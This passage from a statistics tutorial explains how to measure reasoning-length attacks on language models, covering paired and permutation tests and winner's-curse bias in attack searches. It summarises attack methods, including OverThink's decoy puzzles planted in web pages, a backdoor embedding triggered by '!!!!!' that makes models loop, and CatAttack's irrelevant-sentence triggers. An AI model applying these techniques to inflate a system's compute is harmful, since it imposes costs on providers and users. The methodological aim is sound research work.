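A fitted model can estimate lengths beyond the cap, but the estimates depend on the distribution it assumes. Suppose the median attacked run takes 10,000 tokens and 30% of runs reach a cap of 16,000. If lengths are log-normal, *s*, the standard deviation of log length, must be about 0.9, which gives a capped mean of about 10,100 tokens and an uncapped mean of about 14,900. A log-t distribution could match the same median and share of capped runs but have no finite mean.

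### Pairing by question

The next example has eight questions, each with 20 clean runs and 20 attacked runs. No run reached the cap. The table gives the geometric mean for each set of 20.

| Question | Clean | Attacked | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 900 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 850 | 940 | 1.11 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,560 | 1.30 | 0.262 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 1,330 | 0.89 | −0.120 |
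| 5 | 2,400 | 3,360 | 1.40 | 0.336 |
| 6 | 3,100 | 3,720 | 1.20 | 0.182 |
| 7 | 5,000 | 8,700 | 1.74 | 0.554 |
| 8 | 9,000 | 9,360 | 1.04 | 0.039 |

The average log ratio is 0.220, so the typical length ratio is e<sup>0.220</sup> = 1.25.

Miller gives two ways to calculate the standard error of such a difference. The unpaired version treats the clean and attacked results as if they came from unrelated sets of questions, and combines their standard errors as √(SE<sub>clean</sub>² + SE<sub>attack</sub>²). The paired version first takes the difference *d<sub>i</sub>* on each question, here the log ratio, and then uses

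SE<sub>paired</sub> = √[ Σ(*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d̄*)² / (*n* − 1) / *n* ],

where *n* is the number of questions and *d̄* is the average difference.

The unpaired standard error is 0.46, mostly because question 8 takes 15 times as much reasoning as question 1 even without the attack. The paired one is 0.076, a sixth as large. An unpaired 95% interval for the length ratio would extend from 0.46 to about 3.4, while the paired interval extends from 1.04 to 1.49. For test scores the gain is smaller. In Miller's example, the scores of two models have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, and pairing halves the variance. (The paper says a reduction of a third, but its own formula gives a half.)

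The paired formula takes one value per question, not one for each of the experiment's 320 runs. Runs of the same question are not independent evidence about questions in general, because they share that question's difficulty and its particular response to the attack. Miller warns that pooling all the repeated answers therefore gives the wrong standard error.

Whole questions can be related as well. Several may use the same poisoned web page, or one problem may appear in several languages. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. If *d<sub>ic</sub>* is the difference on question *i* in group *c*, it equals

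SE<sub>clustered</sub> = (1/*n*) √[ Σ<sub>*c*</sub> ( Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*d<sub>ic</sub>* − *d̄*) )² ].

The formula adds up the deviations within a group before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction raise the standard error, while unrelated ones partly cancel. On scores from Anthropic models, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. When the questions in a group behave alike, the number of groups limits precision more than the number of questions. If the page determines the effect, an attack tested on 100 questions about four poisoned pages is close to an experiment with four observations.

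### Noise from runs and noise from questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise in a comparison of two models into prediction noise, which comes from getting different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from which questions were sampled. For reasoning length, these correspond to 2*s*²/*K* and *t*² in the earlier planning formula, where *K* is the number of runs per question on each side.

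Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging repeated runs helps a good deal. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one run per problem. Pairing alone or averaging over runs alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data are all correctness scores, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ for reasoning length.

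The same calculation applies to log ratios. The variance of the eight log ratios, 0.0465, overstates how much the attack's effect differs between questions, because it also includes noise between runs. If *s* is 0.5, that noise contributes 2 × 0.5²/20 = 0.025. Subtracting it leaves 0.0215, so *t* is about 0.15 rather than the uncorrected 0.22. Even unlimited further runs of the same eight questions would reduce the standard error only from 0.076 to about 0.052.

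The correction matters most when there are few runs per question. In Wang's test on the mathematics set MATH500, with five runs per question, the uncorrected estimate of data variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions does not remove the error because it is present in every question.

Wang also shows how to estimate run-to-run noise efficiently. An experimenter could repeat the whole test five times and calculate the variance of the five overall averages, but five numbers give a very rough estimate. Calculating the variance across runs for each question, then averaging those variances, gives a much more precise estimate from the same runs. In Wang's coin-flip simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the first method's estimates had about 500 times the variance of the second's. With normally distributed log lengths, the factor would be about 100.

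An interval based only on reruns of a fixed set of prompts leaves out data noise, so it is adequate for a claim about those prompts but too narrow for a claim about prompts in general.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends this argument to other choices, such as prompt wording and the model that grades the answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites this work as showing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. Messing's own figure is 53 to 70%, so the corrected standard errors are about 2.1 to 3.3 times the usual ones.

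Neither range is a suitable correction factor for reasoning length. Messing's figure comes from safety and political ideology tests in which one model judges text. Disagreement between judges was the largest source of variance in the safety test, but counting tokens doesn't require a judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Messing scored against an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%.

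The general problem still applies to attack experiments that rely on a single decoy or neutral paragraph. Messing found that 95% intervals for chatbot comparisons, based on a single judge and prompt, did reasonably well with 100 comparisons but contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra data had narrowed the interval around a value specific to one configuration.

### A sign-flip permutation test

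A **permutation test** compares the observed result with the results that would have been equally likely if the attack did nothing. In that case, the labels "clean" and "attacked" are arbitrary. Swapping them on one question changes the sign of its log ratio but not its size, so a log ratio of 0.405 was as likely to be −0.405. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate one log ratio for each question from all its runs.
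2. Average the log ratios, which gives 0.220 in the example.
3. Recalculate the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs. Eight questions have 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations.
4. Count the combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one, and divide by the total.

In the example, four of the 256 sign combinations give an average log ratio of 0.220 or more. One has all eight log ratios positive, and the other three have a single negative log ratio, for question 2, 4 or 8. Reversing every sign in these four gives four more with averages of −0.220 or below, so the two-sided p-value is 8/256 = 0.031.

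The same test gives a confidence interval. The experimenter subtracts a trial value from all eight log ratios, repeats the test, and keeps the trial value if the p-value is above 0.05. In the example, the kept values correspond to length ratios from 1.03 to 1.50. The estimate is 1.25, and the interval barely excludes 1, which would mean no change.

The test does not assume that lengths are normal or log-normal, but it requires the labels to be interchangeable when the attack has no effect. Both conditions therefore need the same number of runs per question, in random order within the same period. If questions share a poisoned page, the experimenter should flip their signs together.

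The evalci library described by Chandrahas includes this test and checks every combination of signs for up to 12 questions. For more than 12, it uses random combinations, and the number of combinations limits how small the p-value can be. With 999, the smallest p-value is 0.001.

### Why five questions are not enough

The log ratios from five questions have only 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible combinations of signs. Even if all five are positive, the all-negative combination is equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/32 = 0.0625. This holds even if the attack makes reasoning 100 times as long on every question and each question is run 1,000 times. The minimum falls to 2/64 = 0.031 with six questions and 2/256 = 0.008 with eight.

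A one-sided test of five questions can reach a p-value of 1/32 = 0.031, but only if the experimenter chose it before seeing the data. A *t*-test can also give a smaller p-value for five questions because it assumes log ratios follow a normal distribution, but five values are too few to check that assumption.

Another option is to reshuffle individual runs between the clean and attacked sets, separately for each prompt. With five runs on each side, there are 252 ways to divide one prompt's runs and about a trillion ways for five prompts together, so the p-value can be extremely small. A small p-value can show that the attack changed reasoning length on at least one of those five prompts, but not that it would do so on a sixth. If an attack makes reasoning 20 times as long on five prompts, that is still strong evidence about those prompts.

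### Resampling whole questions

A **bootstrap** estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. In this example, the experimenter draws eight questions at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and keeps all 40 runs of each question drawn. One sample might contain question 7 twice and question 4 not at all. The experimenter draws about 10,000 samples this way, calculates the average log ratio of each, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those averages as a 95% interval.

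The bootstrap must draw whole questions rather than runs, or it would treat related runs as independent. Kaplan follows this rule when testing whether a model's behaviour has changed after further training. In two of these tests, the model answers 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and Kaplan resamples the 30 questions instead of the 180 paraphrases. An experimenter with several related questions per web page should likewise resample the pages.

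A bootstrap works for almost any summary statistic. To measure cost, the experimenter can calculate the ratio of total tokens in attacked runs to total tokens in clean runs for each bootstrap sample. Questions with long reasoning then have more weight, as they do in the bill. The experimenter can bootstrap a ratio of medians or 90th percentiles in the same way, but extreme percentiles remain unreliable in small samples.

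With few questions, however, the interval tends to be too narrow. In the example it runs from about 1.08 to 1.43, while the permutation test gives 1.03 to 1.50. It is about a quarter narrower on the log scale, mainly because it does not account for the error in estimating the spread from only eight values.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports the same problem in simulations of small evaluations. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items. One variant, which adds a little random noise to the resampled data, reached the intended rate on numerical scores, but Arawjo still advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Wang's finding that the bootstrap agrees with the sign test and the usual standard-error formula does not contradict this, because it relies on large-sample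 approximations.

Arawjo's simulations used scores with fixed limits, such as right or wrong, or ratings from 1 to 5. Reasoning length has no natural upper limit, so a bootstrap on raw token counts could do even worse. As a cautious convention, Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would rule out the eight-question example. The exact permutation test controls the false-positive rate at any sample size if the labels are interchangeable, but it has little power when the sample is small.

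### When a *t*-test is adequate

A paired *t*-test on the eight log ratios divides their mean by its standard error, giving 0.220/0.076 = 2.89 and a p-value of 0.023. The permutation test gives a similar result because the log ratios are fairly symmetrical and have no outliers. Taking logarithms, averaging several runs and subtracting one condition from the other all help produce data like this. With 15 or 20 questions and log ratios like these, the choice between the two tests will rarely matter.

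An extreme value can make the *t*-test misleading. Suppose the attack lengthens the reasoning on question 7 by a factor of 20 instead of 1.74. The typical length ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.69, but the *t*-test's p-value also rises, from 0.023 to 0.19, because the outlier increases the standard error proportionally more than the average. The sign-flip test's p-value stays at 0.031.

Two other tests depend less on the exact sizes of the log ratios. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes with their ranks and gives a p-value of 0.039 in both versions of the example. The sign test counts only how many questions had longer reasoning, seven out of eight, and gives 0.070. Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing numerical scores in small samples, and the sign test as a more cautious alternative. The experimenter should choose one test in advance, since trying all four and reporting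 the lowest p-value would produce more false positives.

A *t*-test on raw token counts is much riskier. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values with a finite variance are approximately normal. The number of values needed depends on the tail. Suppose one run in 50 loops until it reaches a cap of 32,000 tokens, and all other runs take between 600 and 1,400 tokens, averaging 1,000. The true mean is 1,620. A sample of ten runs contains no loop 82% of the time, and every 95% confidence interval from such a sample lies entirely below 1,620. The intervals therefore contain the true mean in at most 18% of samples, instead of the intended 95%. Even with 100 runs, 13% of samples contain no loop.

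Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that methods based on the central limit theorem suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually give error bars that are far too small on small, specialised ones. For evaluations with many questions, Miller recommends the same methods and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. The two positions mostly concern different sample sizes. Most attack experiments use far fewer than a few hundred independent questions, so the warning about small samples is more relevant to them, especially for means of raw token counts.

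### What a mixed-effects model adds

A **mixed-effects model** analyses all the runs at once and estimates the variation between questions separately from the variation between runs. A simple version for this kind of experiment is

ln *L* = μ + *a<sub>q</sub>* + (β + *b<sub>q</sub>*)*x* + ε,

where *x* is 1 for an attacked run and 0 for a clean one. The term *a<sub>q</sub>* describes how long question *q* usually takes, and *b<sub>q</sub>* describes how far the attack's effect on that question differs from the average effect, β. The remaining term, ε, is run-to-run variation. The standard deviations of *b<sub>q</sub>* and ε are the *t* and *s* of the earlier formulas, and e<sup>β</sup> is the typical length ratio.

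If every question has the same number of clean and attacked runs, the model normally gives the same estimate and standard error as the paired formula, so it adds little to the eight-question example. It helps when some questions have more runs than others, because it gives the noisier questions less weight. It can also include several decoys, neutral paragraphs or sessions at once. Messing fits a model of this kind with the statistics package lme4 to estimate how much of the variance comes from questions, prompt wordings, models and their combinations. A small pilot can then show whether adding questions, texts or runs would improve precision most.

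Messing treats questions and prompt wordings as random samples from a larger population, but treats models as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. This approach suits most attack experiments. A result for three models describes only those three, and running the same eight questions on each model still gives a sample of eight questions, not 24 independent ones.

Leaving out *b<sub>q</sub>* is the most damaging mistake, because the model then assumes that the attack has the same proportional effect on every question. This makes the standard error too small, much as counting repeated runs as separate questions does. With only five or six questions, even the full model estimates *t* poorly, sometimes as exactly zero, which again makes the standard error too small. The standard version also treats runs that hit the cap as finished, so an experiment with many capped runs needs a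 version that handles incomplete observations.

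## Why the best attack found in a search looks stronger than it is

The tests described so far assume that the experimenter chose the attack before measuring it. Many attack papers instead try many candidate prompts and report the one that produced the longest reasoning. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) lists several methods that use the target model's responses to guide such a search. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) evolves prompts using a score that increases with output length and a fixed limit on evaluations. The candidate with the highest score has usually had some runs that were long by chance, so its score overstates its effect, a bias statisticians call the **winner's curse**.

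### One hundred attacks that do nothing

A candidate's measured log ratio is its true log ratio plus noise from its runs. If the experimenter chose the candidate in advance, the noise is zero on average. Choosing the highest of many measured values favours candidates whose noise happened to be positive.

Suppose an experimenter tries 100 suffixes that have no effect and runs each one five times. The standard deviation of log length, *s*, is 0.5, and the experimenter already knows the typical clean length.

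1. Each suffix's average log length has a standard error of 0.5/√5 = 0.224.
2. Every true log ratio is zero, so the 100 measured log ratios are draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.224.
3. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average.
4. The best suffix therefore has an expected log ratio of 2.51 × 0.224 = 0.56, which is an apparent length ratio of e<sup>0.56</sup> = 1.75.

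In this search of 100 suffixes, the best one appears to lengthen reasoning by 75% even though it does nothing. A standard test that ignores the other 99 would give it a p-value of about 0.012. In 92% of such searches, at least one suffix would appear to lengthen reasoning by a statistically significant amount.

The table repeats the calculation for other searches.

| Candidates | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 20 runs each | 100 runs each |
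|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.16 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.06 | 2.06 | 1.44 | 1.18 |

*Apparent length ratio of the best candidate when no candidate has any effect, with s = 0.5*

On the log scale, the bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. These figures assume log-normal lengths, and a heavier tail would usually make them larger. If the experimenter estimates the clean length from a few runs, the average bias stays the same, but an unusually short set of clean runs makes every candidate look stronger.

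### When some candidates do work

A search can find a real effect and still exaggerate it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let *w* be the standard deviation of the true log ratios across candidates, and *n* the number of runs of each. On average, the share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate that is real is

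*w*² / (*w*² + *s*²/*n*).

Suppose the 100 suffixes have no effect on average but differ in their individual effects, with *w* = 0.2. With five runs each, the best one has an apparent length ratio of about 2.12, but only 44% of its lead on the log scale is real, so its true ratio is about 1.40. With 20 runs each, the best suffix's apparent ratio falls to 1.78 but its true ratio rises to 1.55, so the extra runs select a stronger attack even though the reported effect is smaller.

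The strongest of the 100 suffixes would have a true ratio of about 1.65, but the search often misses it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that researchers use "winner's curse" both for the gap between the estimate and the chosen option's true value (here 2.12 against 1.40) and for the gap between the estimate and the best option's true value (2.12 against 1.65). The relevant figure for a claim about the chosen suffix is 1.40. A provider worried about what a more thorough attacker could find would care more about 1.65.

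Hu and Tang measured the bias in real prompt searches, using accuracy rather than reasoning length. In one test, they ran GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, with only 16 validation questions, then scored the program it chose on 600 new questions. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, the improvement was 38.8 percentage points on the validation questions but 19.2 on the new ones. On Banking77, where it sorts bank customers' requests, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. With the same optimiser and budget, the validation score therefore showed about twice the real gain on TREC and an almost entirely false gain on Banking77. Researchers could not have told these cases apart from the validation scores alone.

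### The search in OverThink

Kumar and colleagues use a search of this kind to improve the decoy puzzles in their OverThink attack. They treat each token count as a noisy reward. Their algorithm scores each decoy by running it several times with a dummy question and a dummy web page and averaging the logarithms of the reasoning-token counts. It then gives some high-scoring decoys to a language model, which writes new variants, and the algorithm scores these the same way. After a set number of rounds, it picks the decoy with the highest score.

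Averaging over runs reduces the noise, and the logarithms stop one very long run from deciding the result. More importantly, Kumar and colleagues report a new measurement rather than the search score. They insert the chosen decoys into the web pages for five FreshQA questions and measure the reasoning again, so a decoy that won through lucky runs has no advantage.

The search is meant to maximize the expected number of tokens, but it averages the logarithms of the token counts, which tracks the geometric mean. It can therefore pass over a decoy that produces more tokens on average if that decoy's lengths vary more. The algorithm also never re-tests earlier decoys, so one that scored well by luck can keep serving as a model for new variants.

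As printed, the algorithm also gives each new decoy a score from a single run. If the final choice includes those scores, much of the benefit of averaging disappears, because the highest score will tend to be a noisy one. For 100 useless candidates, the table above shows an apparent ratio of 3.50 with single runs and 1.75 with averages of five. The line that adds the single-run score may be a misprint that isn't in the code.

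The five questions can also introduce a smaller bias. Kumar and colleagues used them to test four versions of the attack on each of two models. With *s* = 0.5 and one run per question, the best of four equally effective versions would look about 26% stronger than it was. This bias is far too small to explain the increases they report, but it would matter for a claim that one version is slightly better than another.

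The genetic algorithm in *Inducing Overthink* is less protected against noise during the search because it scores each candidate on a single response. It also standardizes the scores within each generation, then returns the candidate with the highest score from any generation. If it works exactly as described, this could favour a candidate that stood out in a weak generation. For example, a 3,000-token response scores 4 on length in a generation with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 500, while an 8,000-token response scores only 2 in a generation with a mean of 6,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000.

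### Fresh runs and held-out questions

The simplest remedy is to run the chosen attack again and report only the new runs. In the example with 100 useless suffixes, the search takes 500 runs. Another 50 runs of the winning suffix would give an expected log ratio of zero, with a 95% margin of about a factor of 1.15 in either direction. Including its original five runs in the estimate would bring back an apparent increase of about 5%.

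Hu and Tang tested a similar check on their own prompt searches. They scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions the search had not used, at about a tenth of the search's cost. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 percentage points to 5.7. The remaining error was still about as large as a typical gain, so an estimate from a small confirmation set is imprecise even without the bias.

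Rerunning the same questions corrects for lucky runs, but a candidate may also happen to suit the particular questions used in the search. Suppose each of 100 candidates has no effect on average, but its log ratio varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even with unlimited runs on five questions, the best candidate would show an increase of about 25%. The increase would be real for those five questions but would disappear on others. An attacker who knows exactly which question users will ask can exploit it, but a claim about questions in general must be tested on questions that were not used in the search.

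When questions are scarce, an experimenter can reuse them by splitting them several ways. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze the shortlist of candidates when the search ends, then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions into two parts. They use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and average the results over the splits. Their main experiments give each candidate a weight proportional to e<sup>score</sup>. On a scale from 0 to 1, a candidate that scores 0.8 gets only 1.22 times the weight of one that scores 0.6, so the result reflects the whole shortlist more than its best candidate. An attacker would use only the best candidate, and to represent that, the weighting would have to favour high scores much more strongly.

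Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the performance of a prompt from that of the search procedure that produced it. Showing that a particular suffix doubles reasoning length requires fresh runs of that suffix. Showing that a search of 500 runs finds such a suffix requires several independent searches, each followed by fresh runs, because a single search may have been unusually successful.

The same distinction applies when a paper reports the longest of several attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are often not comparable because some count the best of many tries and others count a single try. With *s* = 0.5, the longest of ten clean runs is typically 2.2 times the usual length. An experimenter who reports the longest of ten attacked runs should therefore compare it with the longest of ten clean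 runs.

### Giving a harmless control the same search

An optimised attack is selected from many attempts but is usually compared with a benign control that had only one. A fairer comparison selects the control through the same search. If the experimenter tried 100 decoys with five runs each, they should also try 100 neutral texts with five runs each and keep the one with the longest reasoning. Fresh runs of both selected texts then show whether the best decoy lengthens reasoning more than the best neutral text.

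Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used this approach to study whether models learn new problems by training on their own answers. They gave an untrained copy of the model the same evaluation as the trained ones. They counted a problem as newly learned if the model failed it in all 128 early attempts and solved it at least once in 128 later ones. By this rule, the untrained copy appeared to have learned 7 of 25 problems.

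Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven, but when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison across 110 pairs of evaluations of untrained models, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the problems as new. A single control search can mislead in the same way. In the example with 100 useless suffixes, the best apparent ratio averages about 1.75, but a single search can easily give anything from 1.5 to 2.2.

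If repeating the whole control search would take too much compute, the experimenter can use a few hundred stored clean runs instead. They draw 100 groups of five runs at random, record the highest group average, and repeat this thousands of times. The resulting distribution shows how high the search's best average would be if no candidate had any effect. It leaves out any real differences between neutral texts, which can be measured only by searching over actual texts.

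### Fixing the plan and the stopping point

An experimenter can also search without meaning to, by trying different summaries, excluding awkward questions or adding runs until the result is significant. Testing after every tenth run, up to 50, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of confirmation runs in advance. An experimenter who wants to check five times can require a p-value below 0.01 each time, which keeps the total false-positive rate to at most 5%.

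The search also needs a limit. With five runs per candidate, about one useless suffix in 1,000 appears to double reasoning length, so an experimenter who keeps searching until a suffix reaches that level will eventually find one, typically after several thousand runs. A written plan should state the number of candidates and runs, the rule for choosing the winner, the held-out questions, and the main comparison.

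Hu and Tang dated their main plan before the first run, but they departed from their plan for a later experiment. In that experiment, they planned four repetitions of each search to test whether a larger question set reduced the gap between reported and real accuracy. The p-values on the two tasks were 0.12 and 0.69. After they added four more repetitions, the combined p-values fell to 0.010 and 0.033. Hu and Tang call the combined results exploratory because they decided to continue after seeing the first set and chose a one-sided test after seeing both. A reader given only the final p-values would have thought the evidence much stronger.

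### Correcting for many models, datasets and variants

Even without a search, a paper that tests four versions of an attack on three models and three datasets makes 36 comparisons. If none of the versions works and the tests are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level.

The **Holm correction** limits the probability of even one false positive. The experimenter sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. The **Benjamini–Hochberg correction** limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The experimenter compares the *i*th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, finds the largest one within its limit, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

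Suppose an experimenter tests one attack on five models.

| Model | p-value | Holm limit | Significant? | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| B | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
| C | 0.021 | 0.0167 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
| D | 0.044 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | No |
| E | 0.400 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

Four results are significant without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm. Holm suits a paper that makes a strong claim about each model it names, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey where a few mistakes in a long list are acceptable. Holm works for any tests, but the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires tests that are independent or related in certain ways. Xu and colleagues also point out that with Benjamini–Hochberg, many real effects loosen the limit for the remaining results. Two attacks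 corrected separately may therefore have different limits, so comparing the number of models each one affects is not fair.

The correction must cover every comparison the experimenter made, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas applied the Holm correction to published MMLU scores for nine language models. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant.

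A correction for multiple comparisons can also make it impossible for a small study to find a significant result. With 36 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0014 to pass the Holm correction. The smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give on eight questions is 0.008, so no result could pass, however strong the attack, and the experimenter would need at least 11 questions. Results from eight questions could pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only if at least six of the 36 comparisons reached the minimum p-value.

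If the experimenter chooses one winner from a search of 100 candidates and tests it once on fresh runs, these corrections are not needed for the 100 candidates, because only one test uses the new data. If the experimenter tests the top five on fresh runs and reports whichever does best, that is another search. The corrections also don't fix exaggerated effect sizes. A result that passes Holm may still have an inflated length ratio because it was the luckiest of 36.

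### Exaggeration without a search

A study of a single attack, chosen in advance, can also overstate the attack's effect if only significant results count. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a **type M (magnitude) error**. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

In the earlier example of a 20% increase tested with ten runs on each side, the significant log ratios average about three times the true one, so the attack would typically appear to lengthen reasoning by 73%. About 2% of the significant results would have the wrong sign. With enough runs for 80% power, the exaggeration ratio falls to 1.12, and the 20% increase would typically appear as 23%. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%.

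To calculate the exaggeration, the experimenter has to assume a true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that this assumption come from outside the study. An experimenter who used the measured 73% instead would calculate a power of about 69% and see little reason to worry.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the idea is. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends reporting the smallest estimate that could have been significant, or adjusting the estimate for bias. In this example, the smallest significant estimate is the 55% calculated earlier, which shows readers that the study could not have reported 20% as significant. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he would not typically use these tools himself because he prefers not to summarize results by statistical significance.

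A type M error comes from discarding non-significant results, so it can occur with only one candidate and disappears if every result is published. Picking the best candidate causes bias even if nobody calculates a p-value, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. Both can affect the same attack's estimate. If an experimenter picks the best of 100 suffixes and tests it on ten fresh runs, the new estimate is free of the bias from the search. But if the experimenter publishes it only when it is significant, the published estimates will again be too high.

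## When an increase is large enough to matter

An increase that appears again in fresh runs may still be too small to matter. If a suffix lengthens reasoning by 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 4%, chance is an unlikely explanation, but few users or companies would notice the difference. Researchers who report that an attack works may mean that the increase is not noise, that it is large enough to matter, or that the model now reasons in a different way, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

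*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) draws similar distinctions in a review of statistical practice. In its running example, a school district testing a reading app decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify buying licences and using teachers' time. The study could show that the app raises scores without showing that it raises them by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

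The tests in the earlier sections help distinguish a real increase in reasoning length from noise. To judge whether the increase is large enough to matter, the experimenter also needs a **smallest effect of interest**, the length ratio below which an increase is unimportant. A claim that the model reasons differently needs evidence from the content of its reasoning or from its answers.

### How attack papers define success

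The simplest criterion is the ratio of mean reasoning lengths with and without the attack. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) added a ten-token suffix to each question. On 50 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, the mean reasoning length of a Llama-based model rose from 574 to 1,914 tokens, a ratio of 3.3. This ratio measures the overall increase in reasoning tokens but not how many runs became longer.

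Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, instead count the runs that reach a cap of 4,000 tokens. For their backdoor attack, Deadlock, they train a single embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, so that the model tends to write "Wait" or "But" after each sentence. They store it as the embedding of the trigger "!!!!!". On four models and three sets of 43 to 50 questions, every triggered run reached the cap, compared with 0 to 14% of clean runs.

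A low cap can make ordinary long reasoning look like a successful attack, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two models with a cap of 20,000 tokens. On the hard AIME problems in the test, 13% and 17% of clean runs reached this cap, compared with 93% and 100% of runs with the trigger.

The two criteria can give very different results for the same attack. On GSM8K, Deadlock multiplied the Llama-based model's mean length by 4.3 with the lower cap and by 28 with the higher one. On AIME, the ratio was only 1.6, because clean runs already averaged 12,367 tokens. The AIME attack would count as a failure under a rule that required the mean to double, even though the share of runs that reached the cap rose from 17% to 100%.

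### Fixed multiples and the rate for clean reruns

A third criterion is the share of responses that exceed some multiple of their original length. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) use multiples of 1.5, 2 and 4 in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. Their attack, CatAttack, adds an irrelevant sentence, or trigger, to a mathematics problem, such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives". They searched for triggers that made DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model, give wrong answers, then tested three of them on reasoning models with 225 problems.

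The earlier calculation for two clean runs of one prompt extends to any multiple *b*. The second run is more than *b* times as long as the first with probability

P(pass) = 1 − Φ(ln *b* / (*s*√2)),

where *s* is again the standard deviation of log length and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares the published shares with this calculation.

| | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
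|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, with trigger | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1, with trigger | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with trigger | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with trigger | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| Clean rerun, *s* = 0.3 | 17.0% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Clean rerun, *s* = 0.5 | 28.3% | 16.3% | 2.5% |
| Clean rerun, *s* = 1.0 | 38.7% | 31.2% | 16.3% |

*Share of responses longer than a multiple of the original, from Rajeev and colleagues, and calculated rates for clean reruns*

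One of the paper's main claims is that the attack doubles response length at least 16% of the time. If *s* is 0.5, rerunning the unchanged prompt would also double the length about 16% of the time. The triggers may still have an effect, because these models may vary less than that on these problems. If *s* were 0.3 for DeepSeek-R1, only 5% of clean reruns would double in length, and noise would not explain most of the 16.2% seen under attack. For the distilled Qwen model, noise alone would explain the doubling rate only if *s* were about 1, slightly more than the average for the chat prompts in the 100-run study.

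The excess over the clean rate is therefore the figure to report. With *s* = 0.5, an attack that lengthens every run by 20% raises the share of runs that double in length from 16% to 23%, an excess of seven percentage points. The clean rate also depends on the reference length. If the experimenter uses the geometric mean of ten clean runs as the reference instead of a single run, only about 9% of new clean runs exceed twice the reference. Attacked runs and clean reruns must therefore be compared with the same reference.

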